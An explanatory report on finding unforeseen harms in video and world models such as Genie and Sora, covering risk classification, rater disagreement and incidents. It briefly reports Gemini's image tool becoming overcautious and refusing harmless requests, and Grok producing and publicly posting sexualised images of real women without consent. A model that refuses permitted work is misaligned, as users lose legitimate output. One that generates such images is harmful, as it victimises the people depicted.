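# How developers look for unforeseen risks in video and world models before release

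## What video and world models do, and why their risks are hard to list in advance

A video model is a generative AI model that produces a short, finished clip, often with sound, from a text description, a picture or another video. Examples include OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance. A world model generates an environment as the user moves through it. If the user turns left, for example, the model might generate a side street that did not exist before the turn. Developers test both kinds of model before release, and much of that testing starts from harms they have already named in a policy. Harms that nobody has named are harder to catch, in large part because of how these models work.

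Researchers also use "world model" to mean a system that predicts the consequences of actions so that a machine can plan and control what it does. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys these systems, where the concern is that a wrong prediction could lead a robot, for instance, to make an unsafe decision. The two senses overlap, since Google also uses its world models to train software agents, but the harms discussed here come from pictures and sound that reach a person.

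### A whole clip at once

Most current video models use diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to real footage, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. In the usual design, the model has to process the entire sequence, including later frames, to compute any one frame, as *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. This helps quality, because the start of a movement can agree with its end, but it is slow. A model of this type took 219 seconds to generate 128 frames, and the user saw nothing until all of them were ready. This design also requires the user to specify everything in advance, which is why such models are not interactive, according to *Causal Forcing++* (2026).

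This arrangement helps a safety team because each request produces one result. The company can check the request before generation begins and, at least in principle, the complete clip before the user receives it.

### One frame after another

A world model cannot work like that, because its frames depend on keys the user has not pressed yet. *WorldMark* (2026), a set of tests for comparing such models, summarizes the difference as "the user acts, and the world responds."

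A session begins with a text description or an image. When the user presses a key, the model uses that key press and the frames it has already generated to produce the next frame. Engineers call this method autoregressive because each output becomes part of the input for the next. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025) describes how to convert an ordinary video diffusion model to run this way.

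The loop is only useful if it runs fast. The 2024 work on slow and fast diffusion models cut the wait for a first picture to 1.3 seconds and then produced about nine frames a second. By November 2026, *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 36 milliseconds per frame, or 28 responses a second, on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a company has very little time to inspect a frame before the user sees it.

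Google's Genie models are the main example below. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, which generates navigable worlds at 720p and 24 frames per second and keeps them largely consistent for several minutes. If the user walks away from a building and returns, the model can draw on frames from up to a minute earlier to show the same building again. Users can also type changes during a session, such as new weather or an additional character, which Google calls "promptable world events".

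Genie 4, which followed in October 2026, added sound that the model generates together with the picture. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, list this "native" audio among its features, as well as more advanced physics and natural human motion. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, characters can speak directly with the user, and continuous interaction is limited to around a minute, while Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes.

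A less visible change is that the session now involves a second model. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, breaks the user's goal into steps, checks whether each step has succeeded and revises the plan when the user intervenes. Gemini's plan, which the user didn't write, therefore helps steer the scene, and a tester who reads only the user's words will miss some of the instructions.

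In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with the two leaders of the Genie project, Shlomi Fruchter explains that the model simulates everything with "no game engine running in the background". In an ordinary video game, designers have built every room and recorded every line of dialogue, so a patient reviewer could go through all of it. A world model has no such inventory to review, because it generates the room behind a door only when somebody opens it.

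Frame-by-frame generation also drifts. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call it harder than generating an entire video because inaccuracies tend to accumulate. Google DeepMind notes that the drift in Genie 4 becomes more noticeable in longer sessions and after several complex text edits. If a scene looks fine for its first ten seconds, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will still look fine at fifty seconds.

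### Harm that no single frame contains

The simplest way to check a video is to check its prompt and then each frame on its own. This catches many harmful videos because they contain at least one harmful image, but it misses harm that comes from how the parts fit together.

The best-documented case is harm that comes from the order of frames. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "temporal risk" for videos whose frames look harmless individually but are harmful in sequence. One of its examples is a Times Square billboard that shows two letters and then two more, which together spell an obscenity. The paper distinguishes actions that become objectionable only as a continuous movement, objects that change into something else over time, and elements such as subtitles that become harmful when one follows another. People do perceive this kind of harm. In *The Temporal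 Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 110 participants saw clips with harmful motion and would have blocked 70.6% of them, but only 16.0% when the same frames were shuffled. Some of the drop may be confusion, because shuffling makes any clip harder to follow.

Sound adds another way for harmless parts to combine into something harmful. Footage of a politician at a lectern and a recorded sentence about closing a bank are each unremarkable, but a video of the politician saying that sentence could start a panic. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "composed harm" for requests in which every input is benign alone and the harm appears only when they are combined. It studies video models that accept text, images, audio and video, which a user can combine in eleven ways (six pairs, four triples and all four at once). Three AI models acting as judges were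 unanimous on only 62.29% of the generated videos, and human inspection showed that they had missed some harm carried jointly by sound and picture. The researchers then turned to three human experts trained for the task, who were unanimous on 96.26%, so the difficulty was mostly with the automated judges.

Recognizing a risk sometimes requires knowing a fact about the world. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who supplies photographs of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of the two people hugging. The photographs and the hug are harmless, but the video is misleading because the event never took place. A checker would have to know who the people are to see the problem.

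World models extend this to places. A model such as Genie 3 continues a photograph beyond its edges, "inventing spaces the camera never saw" (Starling Lab, 2026). *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with Genie's researchers, reported that Google was adding real locations from Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. Google DeepMind lists real-world locations among the things that Genie 4 cannot yet reproduce with perfect accuracy. A viewer could therefore walk out of a real photograph into an invented courtyard with nothing in the picture to mark the boundary. Google puts an invisible watermark on everything Genie 4 generates, which can help to show that the footage is artificial but not which parts of the street are real.

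The user's actions can also create risks. Suppose someone starts in a quiet street at dusk, adds a pedestrian, and steers towards that pedestrian, who keeps moving away. Within half a minute this becomes a chase, although the user never typed a request for one and a still from any moment shows a person on a pavement. Whether the scene is objectionable depends on how long it lasts, what the pedestrian says and what the user types next. Developers can't predict such scenes well, and Google DeepMind lists complex interactions between users, characters and shared environments among its unsolved research problems. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already written that Genie 3's "open-ended and real-time capabilities" create new challenges for safety.

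### Counting the sessions

A small calculation gives an idea of the scale. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), which tests how stable world models remain over long sessions, gives each model a choice of eight keys, plus the option of doing nothing. Ignore the idle option, and suppose that the user presses exactly one of the eight keys every second for 60 seconds, roughly the length of session that Genie 4 supports. There are 8 possibilities for the first second, 8 × 8 = 64 for the first two seconds, and for the whole minute

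8^60 = 2^180 ≈ 1.5 × 10^54

different sessions, all from one starting prompt. Putting the idle option back raises the figure to 9^60, or about 1.8 × 10^57.

No testing programme can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible sessions. A million testers running one-minute sessions around the clock for a year would complete about 5 × 10^11, or roughly one in every 3 × 10^42 possible sessions.

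However, 10^54 counts sequences of key presses, not risks, and it greatly overstates the number of meaningfully different cases to test. A session in which the user turns left at second 12 will usually look much like one in which the turn comes at second 13. Many harmful scenes are also similar, so a tester who has found one scene of pursuit has in effect found a vast number of others like it. But the number also leaves out the starting image, the random noise that can make two sessions differ even when the keys are the same, and, most importantly, the text edits, which aren't limited to eight options. Even with these corrections, every test of a world model covers only a sample of possible sessions, and what it finds depends heavily on who chose the sample and what they had in mind.

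Miao and colleagues compiled a list of twelve categories of video harms by reading the usage policies for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and by surveying dozens of people who work on AI safety. This is a sensible way to collect the risks the field already knows about, but it can't identify those that nobody in the field has thought of yet. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of video models for robotics, finds that existing safety benchmarks cover a limited range of criteria, such as crime, hate, privacy violations and abuse, while unsafe video content is far more diverse.

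Lists of risks also become outdated as models improve. Miao and colleagues noticed that some weaker models seemed safer on the subtler categories, apparently because they were not good enough to depict them. For example, a model that cannot render a coherent sequence of events will not score badly on temporal risk. If the next version can, the earlier score is little evidence that the new version is safe. Similarly, someone writing a test for a silent world model would have had no reason to cover what Genie 4's speaking characters might say.

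### The vocabulary of testing

Developers have several ways to look for known harms, cases where reasonable reviewers disagree, and unforeseen risks, but these methods don't work equally well for all three.

An evaluation is a fixed set of tests, scored the same way each time, that measures how often a model shows a behavior defined in advance. One example is the benchmark by Miao and colleagues, which has 4,400 prompts across its twelve categories. Because the tests stay the same, a company can compare this month's model with last month's.

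Red teaming is a search for harmful behaviour by people or programs that try many approaches and adapt to what they find. In practice, it overlaps with evaluation. Jiang and colleagues call their collection of 11,024 attacks a red-team benchmark. The attacks imitate what an attacker would do, but once the collection is fixed, it works as an evaluation.

A trusted tester is an outside person or organisation that gets access before release, usually under agreed terms. Testers may look for harms on purpose or simply use the model for their own work, which can be just as informative. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) wrote in *Project Genie* that trusted testers of Genie 3 had "uncovered entirely new ways to use it". They meant this as praise, but it is also a warning for a safety team, because the developer probably did not test uses it did not foresee.

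Staged access means releasing a model to successively larger groups and lifting limits as the company learns more. A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on how it built, tested and restricted a model. These documents vary in length and name. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a reasoning model rather than a video model, has sections on safeguards, monitoring after launch, independent external testing and the risk of misuse.

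### The usual order

Work normally starts with a policy that names the known harms. The company turns the policy into evaluations and runs them on successive versions of the model during development. Once a version is worth attacking, staff tend to red-team it, followed at some companies by outsiders. Trusted testers get the model next, then the wider groups of a staged release, and the company typically publishes a system card at or near launch. Google DeepMind describes a shorter form of this sequence for Genie 4, in which internal safety evaluations came before the preview and trusted testers had the model before anyone else outside the company. When a tester reports a harm that nobody had listed, the company can add it to the policy and write an evaluation for it, so that the next version of the model is tested for it from the start.

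## Sorting risks into known, disputed and unanticipated

A harm's class depends on what the developer had written down when the harm appeared, so anyone with access to the company's policies and test records can check the class. Once the company turns a tester's report into a new rule and a new test, the same harm counts as known. The sorting below describes how developers work in practice and isn't an official scheme.

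### What the developer had written down

A harm is known if the developer has a written rule against it and a test that measures how often the model breaks the rule. Graphic violence is a typical example. Known harms need filters and measurement. If 50 of 1,000 violent requests got past the filter last month and only 10 do this month, developers can conclude that the filter has improved without debating what violence means.

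In a grey area, a rule exists or would be easy to write, but informed reviewers disagree about how to apply it. Suppose a policy forbids disrespectful treatment of the dead and a user generates a funeral with an open coffin. Some reviewers will see ordinary mourning, while others will see a corpse on display. A test can't settle this disagreement because it needs an agreed answer to score against. Developers need the judgement of people who know what such a scene means where the user lives.

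A risk is unforeseen if the developer had neither a rule nor a test for it when it appeared. The developer can't filter for such a risk or ask reviewers about it, so finding it before release takes either an open-ended search or luck.

A developer may have a rule against a harm but no test for it yet. That harm is best treated as known, since the developer can write the test at any time. Very broad rules are harder to handle, because if a ban on "harmful content" counted as a rule, no risk could ever be unforeseen. A rule should therefore count only if someone who had never seen the harm could use the rule to write a test that would catch the harm.

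The accidental chase described earlier, in which a user of a world model keeps steering towards a pedestrian who moves away, could pass through all three classes. It would be an unforeseen risk for a developer with rules on violence and sexual content but none on pursuit. If the company then banned frightening pursuit, reviewers would probably disagree about the ban, because people also chase each other in a game of tag. The risk would become known only once the company had a rule that most reviewers applied in the same way, such as requiring the model to end any pursuit in which the character has begged the user to stop.

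Developers' public statements roughly follow this sorting. In its system card for Sora 2, OpenAI named two specific risks, the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos. It also said it was concentrating on areas where context is "especially important" and on risks that are "still emerging and are not fully understood". The remark about context fits grey areas well, but an "emerging" risk is one that somebody at the company has already noticed, so the wording does not cover risks that nobody has thought of.

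At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of videos and of images showing photorealistic people. Unlike a filter, a restriction like this also prevents harms that nobody has identified, as long as they depend on the restricted input, but it blocks harmless uploads too. At Google, Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave a small group of academics and creators early access to Genie 3, partly to "build our understanding of risks", which suggests that they didn't expect their own list of risks to be complete.

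### The four areas of car safety

Makers of automated cars have a similar problem and a formal method for handling it. The standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. According to BSI, the British standards body, it deals with dangerous behaviour caused by the limits of what a system can do, while a separate series, ISO 26262, covers systems that fail.

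A camera with no faulty parts can still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky, so an engineer who looks for faulty parts won't find the danger. Adding a second camera of the same type doesn't help, as the software company itemis points out, because it has the same weakness. Generative models can also cause harm without malfunctioning. A video model that produces a cruel clip may be following the prompt, as its designers intended. Like identical cameras, ten testers with the same background may all overlook the same thing.

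The standard's method is to sort situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the engineers know about them, which gives four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: nothing to fix | Area 2: improve the system, then judge the remaining risk |
| Unknown | Area 4: harmless, but nobody has checked | Area 3: search, so that the danger becomes known |

Engineers begin by listing the driving situations they can think of and working out which are dangerous. They improve the car's behaviour in those situations, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Searching for dangers missing from the list is a separate job, with its own chapter in ISO's draft of the standard. A new danger found during a test drive moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and then to Area 1 if the engineers fix it. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, an introduction from a maker of engineering software,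 gives priority to turning unknown dangers into known ones.

For a video or world model, known harms correspond to Area 2 and unforeseen risks to Area 3. Area 4 has no counterpart in the three-way sorting, but it helps explain why the search takes so much effort. Most of the 10^54 possible one-minute sessions in a world model are presumably harmless, but a tester can't tell an unexplored harmless session from an unexplored harmful one without playing it, so most of the effort goes into harmless sessions.

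The comparison breaks down over disputed cases. The car standard has none, because every country agrees on what counts as a collision. Reviewers of generated content may disagree about which column a scene belongs in, and testing can't settle the disagreement.

Misuse is the other difficulty. The first version of the standard (ISO, 2019) included "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but left out the deliberate alteration of a system, which it called "feature abuse". As an example of foreseeable misuse, Ansys describes a distracted driver who misses a warning. Engineers have to plan for that driver, but somebody who rewires the car is outside the standard. A user who works for hours to trick a video model past its filters is more like the person who rewires the car, but developers have to plan for that user too, because much of the harm comes from people who are trying to cause it.

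AI companies often run into this kind of poor fit when they borrow from older fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models and were written for narrower systems.

### Known and unknown risks in SaferAI's framework

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has a framework for general-purpose models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides identifying risks into three tasks: classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modelling how either could cause harm.

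For known risks, the developer starts from published research and lists such as the AI Risk Repository. The developer may exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must record the reasons.

For unknown risks, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, by both staff and outsiders, that isn't limited to predefined categories. They ask that testers explore the system methodically and have the right expertise and enough time and access. They also want companies to promise not to interfere with or suppress what outside testers find.

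Their example of an unforeseen factor is a new route to a familiar harm. Developers had worried that a language model might pick up dangerous biological knowledge in training. Once models could take in very long documents, they could get that knowledge from the user, so an assessment that considered only the training data was out of date. Similarly, a company might remove every private individual from a video model's training data, but the model could still produce a video of somebody's neighbour if the user uploaded a photograph of her.

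After a discovery like this, the developer goes back to its risk assessment, much as car testers move a new danger from Area 3 to Area 2. The framework has no category for disputed risks either, probably because it deals with catastrophes, and reviewers seldom disagree about whether a biological weapon is harmful.

Campos and colleagues, however, call a risk "known" if the literature describes it, whether or not anyone at the company has read that literature. In the three-way sorting used here, the same risk is unforeseen if the company had no rule or test for it. Their definition is better for judging whether a company researched risks adequately, but the narrower one is better for deciding what to do next, because published research can't improve a company's filters if nobody there has read it.

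### How companies score on looking for unknown risks

SaferAI's criteria are also used to grade companies, and the marks for looking for unknown risks are close to zero. In July 2025, OpenAI scored 3% and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 0%, according to *Risk Identification* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Looking for unknown risks counted for 20% of the risk identification mark, which counted for 25% of the total, so a company that ignored them would lose only 5% of its overall grade.

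A larger assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. On finding previously unknown risks, nine companies scored 0%, which means that their frameworks didn't mention the subject. The other three scored no more than 10%, the score for barely acknowledging it. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red teaming might turn up new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve described an explicit plan to look for new categories of risk.

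The companies scored higher for their coverage of known risks, with OpenAI at 63% and Google DeepMind at 43%. A lack of methods doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two kinds of score, since Stelling and colleagues point to published ways of doing open-ended red teaming. OpenAI had even committed to looking for new risks in an earlier version of its framework, which included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk as they emerged.

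The scores measure what companies promise in public, so a company that searches hard but writes little about it will score low. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues didn't count it because they graded only the frameworks. The frameworks also cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not video. OpenAI used internal red teamers to look for new challenges in Sora 2, whatever its framework promised. The near-zero scores are therefore good evidence that companies avoid committing to this kind of search, but weak evidence about how much of it their video teams do.

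Individual companies' positions may also have changed since they were scored. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before a major revision in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### How sexualised images of real people changed class

The risk of sexualised images made without consent moved through these classes over about nine years. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of well-known actresses swapped in. Reddit already banned pornography that people had not agreed to appear in, but it did not extend the rule to faked footage until February 2018. The harm was unanticipated for those few months, at least in Reddit's rules, and known afterwards.

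Non-consensual deepfake pornography soon became one of the best-documented harms in the field. The Amsterdam company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Anyone who built an image or video generator after that had public evidence that some users would try to make such material with it.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had a rule. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. It also had a warning about its own product. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge tried the "spicy" setting of Grok's new video generator and got a topless video of the singer Taylor Swift, although the request had not mentioned nudity. Consumer groups asked US authorities to investigate the same month.

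Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women with requests for Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly under the women's own posts, and some of the images showed children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and X restricted the feature that January.

By the test above, this was not an unforeseen risk. The rule existed, and a developer could easily have tested it by giving the model photographs of consenting adults, asking it to undress them, and counting how often it complied. It is less clear how much of this testing xAI did. Either way, the controls on a known harm failed, and an open-ended search for risks would have added little.

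However, a ban on pornography doesn't clearly cover one part of the case, a picture of a woman in a bikini. Such a picture is an ordinary holiday photograph if she posted it herself, but this one was harmful because it was edited without her consent. Neither a nudity filter nor a reviewer who sees only the finished image can detect the lack of consent. To apply the rule, reviewers would need to know where the picture came from and who asked for the change.

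Part of this is now law in the EU. A ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, was added to the AI Act by an amendment that came into force in July. In the EU, a company can no longer treat this rule as a matter of its own policy, but it still has to write the tests, and someone still has to decide the borderline cases.

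### Unforeseeable or unexamined

The Grok case also supports an objection to the idea of unforeseen risks. When a company says nobody expected a harm, you can often find an outsider who did. In such cases, "unforeseen" may just mean that the company ignored the risk, and the word lets it present a failure to listen as bad luck.

Risks that outsiders predicted can still be hard for a developer to pick out in advance. Outsiders make many predictions, and people mostly remember the ones that came true. If critics publish 200 warnings before a model's release and 10 turn out to be right, those 10 look obvious afterwards, but the company had no way of knowing beforehand which of the 200 to worry about. Many warnings are also too vague to use. "People will abuse this" is nearly always correct, but it doesn't tell a tester what to test.

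This reply works against vague warnings but not against specific ones. A warning is specific if it meets the same standard as a rule, which is that someone who has never seen the harm could write a test from it. If checking each of the 200 warnings took a tester two days, the whole list would take 400 working days, or about a month for a team of twenty. That would be a modest expense for a company that can afford to train a leading video model, so the company could check every warning rather than guess which ones will come true.

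The objection is therefore right about only some unforeseen risks. A harm is unexamined if the developer could have identified it in advance from a specific warning, an incident with a similar product or by thinking through what a new feature allows, but did not look. A harm is unforeseeable if nobody could have identified it with the information available at the time. For example, no tester could have flagged a harmless hand gesture that became the sign of a violent movement six months after a model's release. Both kinds count as unforeseen under the operational test because the developer had no rule or test for them, but only an unexamined harm is a failure of diligence.

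Many cases fall between these extremes. Nobody may have published a warning about long documents and dangerous biology before models could read long documents, but an expert who considered the new feature might well have seen the problem. The car standard's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is useful here because it makes the test whether a competent team should have predicted the harm, rather than whether somebody did. Hindsight will still distort the answer, so it helps to ask people who don't yet know what happened.

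If a developer followed the rule that Campos and colleagues propose and wrote down its reasons for leaving out each risk, its records would often show whether it had considered a harm and dismissed it or had never thought of it. Few companies do this, and without such records an outsider can't tell which happened. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what their frameworks exclude. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, did explain why it left out several risks, including models that copy themselves. It considered the research on these risks too immature, a reason that readers can at least assess.

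The two kinds of unforeseen risk also need different remedies. To reduce unexamined harms, a company can read existing warnings, study what went wrong with similar products and talk to the people most likely to be targets. This is fairly cheap, and most of it can happen before the model is finished. To find unforeseeable harms, the company has to rely on open-ended testing, which may reveal behaviour that nobody could have predicted, and on watching closely what users do after release. If newspapers had already reported most of the harms that surprised a company, more testing by the same people is unlikely to help much.

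## Content that cultures judge differently

Reviewers' disagreements about grey areas often reflect where they live or what they believe. Typical subjects are religion, dress, nudity, historical violence, political figures and the dead. A single worldwide rule on any of these tends to be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

A ban on pictures of sacred figures would suit the many Muslims who object to any picture of Muhammad, but it would also stop an Orthodox Christian from generating an icon of Christ. In video, problems with dress often come from what somebody does to it. A woman with uncovered hair is unremarkable in most countries, but a clip of a stranger pulling off a woman's headscarf shows an attack on her religion. *SafeGen-Bench* lists removing religious attire among the actions that can convey hatred in a video.

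Ninny Wan, a product lead for AI content safety at Google, told the podcast Convo AI World that expectations about nudity differ between parts of the world and that Google has to account for this. She thinks labelling work raises questions such as "is this sexual in all countries or just some countries?"

Whether a depiction of historical violence is acceptable depends on its purpose. German law forbids the public display of Nazi symbols but exempts teaching and art, so the same footage of a Nazi march can be legal in a school film and criminal in a recruitment video. Mocking a head of state is ordinary satire in France, but in Thailand, mocking the king can lead to prison. A developer that applied the strictest country's law everywhere would ban political satire. Cultures also differ on showing the dead. Australian broadcasters warn Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander viewers before showing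 people who have died, while many families elsewhere display photographs of dead relatives at home. Relatives may object to any new depiction, as some did to Sora 2's videos of dead public figures.

### Gemini's image generator, February 2024

Google's Gemini app gave an early public example of a global rule that worked for most requests but failed badly for some. Google added an image generator to the app in early February 2024 and stopped it from generating pictures of people about three weeks later.

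Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to return people of various ethnicities, because Gemini has users all over the world. That is a reasonable default when the user hasn't specified whom to show.

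History was one of the contexts Google overlooked in its Gemini image tool. According to the technology site MobileSyrup, Gemini produced racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported the tool's pause on 22 February, after critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke".

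A day later, Raghavan named two causes. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on, though Raghavan would not promise that Gemini would never again produce something offensive.

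People argued fiercely about Google's motives, but few would have defended the soldiers as accurate. This was therefore more an unexamined risk than a grey area, and Google seems to have created it while fixing a known one. Nobody had worked out when the instruction to show a range of people should not apply. A tester with a short list of historical prompts would probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

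### Finding reviewers and collecting their ratings

When content really is disputed, developers usually start with reviewers from the places concerned. The most detailed public example covers text models. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise that IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, ran in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Partner institutes helped recruit 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to look for cultural bias in four language models.

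Before working with a model, the experts collected examples of bias from their own countries and voted on which kinds mattered most. They started from the categories of a benchmark written for the United States. The Indian group added caste, the South Korean group added physical appearance, and the Vietnamese participants explained that age bias in their country tends to work against the young. Recruiting by region changed both the list of risks and the ratings, so it is also a cheap way to find harms a developer has overlooked. Outside red teams recruit local experts for the same reason.

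The experts then flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The acceptance rate was 67.2% for responses in regional languages but only 49.2% for those in English. IMDA interprets this as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the experts' language skills also played a part. Differences between annotators may also have contributed, since annotators appointed for each country scored the regional-language responses and IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English ones.

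Participants and annotators also often disagreed about the English results. Of 829 flagged responses, annotators accepted 408, rejected 408 and left 13 as disputed. Some rejections may be due to the contest rules, which gave points for successful finds and so encouraged participants to submit doubtful ones. But annotators also said they struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a sliding scale. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA pointed out that many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

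At the in-person event, each country had only one appointed annotator, and IMDA concluded that several would have been better for the regional languages. With only one rating per response, nobody can tell a clear case from a disputed one. A second, online round with 308 participants collected more responses but did not compare countries on the same prompts either. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) moved to another subject, testing AI applications for data leaks with over 80 participants from 14 countries.

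*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025), a Korean project, collected three independent ratings for each of its 11,480 test items, 430 of which are for video. The items cover 35 kinds of risk, which experts adapted from two international lists using relevance to Korean society as one criterion. The experts wrote the first tenth of the items, and trained crowd workers produced the rest. The project stored each item's three ratings separately. This matters because a developer can't recover disagreement between raters after merging their ratings into one label.

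Lim and colleagues also tested Google's Veo 2 on the video items. On a scale from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe), 53.3% of the results scored 4 or 5, and Veo's own safeguards blocked another 15.8%. Direct requests averaged 4.06, while the 16 role-playing requests that got through averaged 2.44. An AI model scored one representative frame per clip, so the pilot could not have caught a harmful gesture or sequence. The researchers did not calibrate the AI scores against human ones, and no Korean viewer judged the videos, although the prompts were Korean.

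### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose that a developer shows a clip to a panel, half from group A and half from group B. In group A 10% of raters call the clip harmful, and in group B 70% do. The average is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%,

so a majority rule passes a clip that most of group B rejects. Group B would have to supply two thirds of the panel before the average reached 50%. If it supplied a tenth, which is more realistic for a minority, the average would fall to 16% and the clip would look almost uncontroversial.

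Developers often rely on three to five ratings per item, so the result depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. If the raters judge independently, the chance that at least three out of five call a clip harmful can be calculated from the share of all potential raters who would call it harmful.

| Who sits on the panel | Share who call the clip harmful | Chance that a panel of five rejects it |
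|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 10% | 1% |
| Both groups equally | 40% | 32% |
| Group B only | 70% | 84% |

The average alone can't show whether the groups disagree with each other. If 40% of each group had objected, the average would be the same, but the disagreement would be between individuals rather than groups. Developers can tell these situations apart by comparing pairs of raters. In the original example, two people from group A agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and two from group B agree 58% of the time, but one from each agree only 34% of the time. If 40% of both groups had objected, every kind of pair would agree 52% of the time. High agreement within groups and low agreement between them means that the groups judge the content differently.

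*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 1,000 generated images and their prompts. Its dataset, DIVE, contains ratings from 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Between 20 and 30 groups rated each image on a five-point scale of harm.

Their measure of agreement compares the disagreement they observed with what chance would produce:

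agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The DIVE raters scored 0.24 for agreement, on a scale where perfect agreement scores 1 and random answers score 0. They disagreed about three quarters as much as people answering at random. The researchers deliberately favoured images on which earlier reviewers had disagreed, so the figure doesn't describe generated images in general.

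Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the splits followed group lines by dividing the agreement within each group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A result above 1 means that the group's members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored highest, at about 1.4. Raters of that age as a whole scored barely above 1, so a developer that grouped its raters only by age would have missed this difference.

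The researchers then simulated small panels by drawing five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that the first panel usually flagged and the second usually passed. For Black, Latino and South Asian raters, they found 24 to 28 such images per group among the 450 that tested for bias, or roughly 5 to 6%. Trained policy reviewers and two automatic safety classifiers also passed many of the biased images that the larger pool had flagged. A developer should know about a minority's objection before overruling it, even though the objection may be wrong.

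The wording of the question also affects the ratings. When asked how harmful an image was to themselves, on a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters gave an average of 1.2 and white raters 0.77. When asked how harmful other people would find it, their averages were closer, at 1.35 and 1.15. Both questions are worth asking, since people can recognise some harms that they don't feel themselves.

All of the DIVE raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the study compares communities within those two countries, and its ratings can't substitute for those of viewers in Seoul or Cairo. Some of its group labels are also very broad. The "East Asian" group, for example, combined the recruitment platform's East Asian and Middle Eastern categories, which may well disagree about religion and dress.

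Asking an AI model to imitate each group would be far cheaper than using real raters. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small model, and its ratings correlated with the real ones at only 0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Newer and larger models may do better, but a developer would have to check them against real raters before relying on them.

### Choosing a rule

Once the developer knows who disagrees, it has four main options.

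| Decision | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Global block | The harm is severe and follows the clip wherever people repost it | People for whom the content is harmless lose it |
| Regional rule | The harm or the law belongs to one place | Clips cross borders, and migrants and travellers get the wrong rule |
| Context rule | Purpose or setting decides, as with a history lesson | Somebody has to establish the context, and users can lie about it |
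| Permission | The objection is mainly one of taste | Some viewers will be offended |

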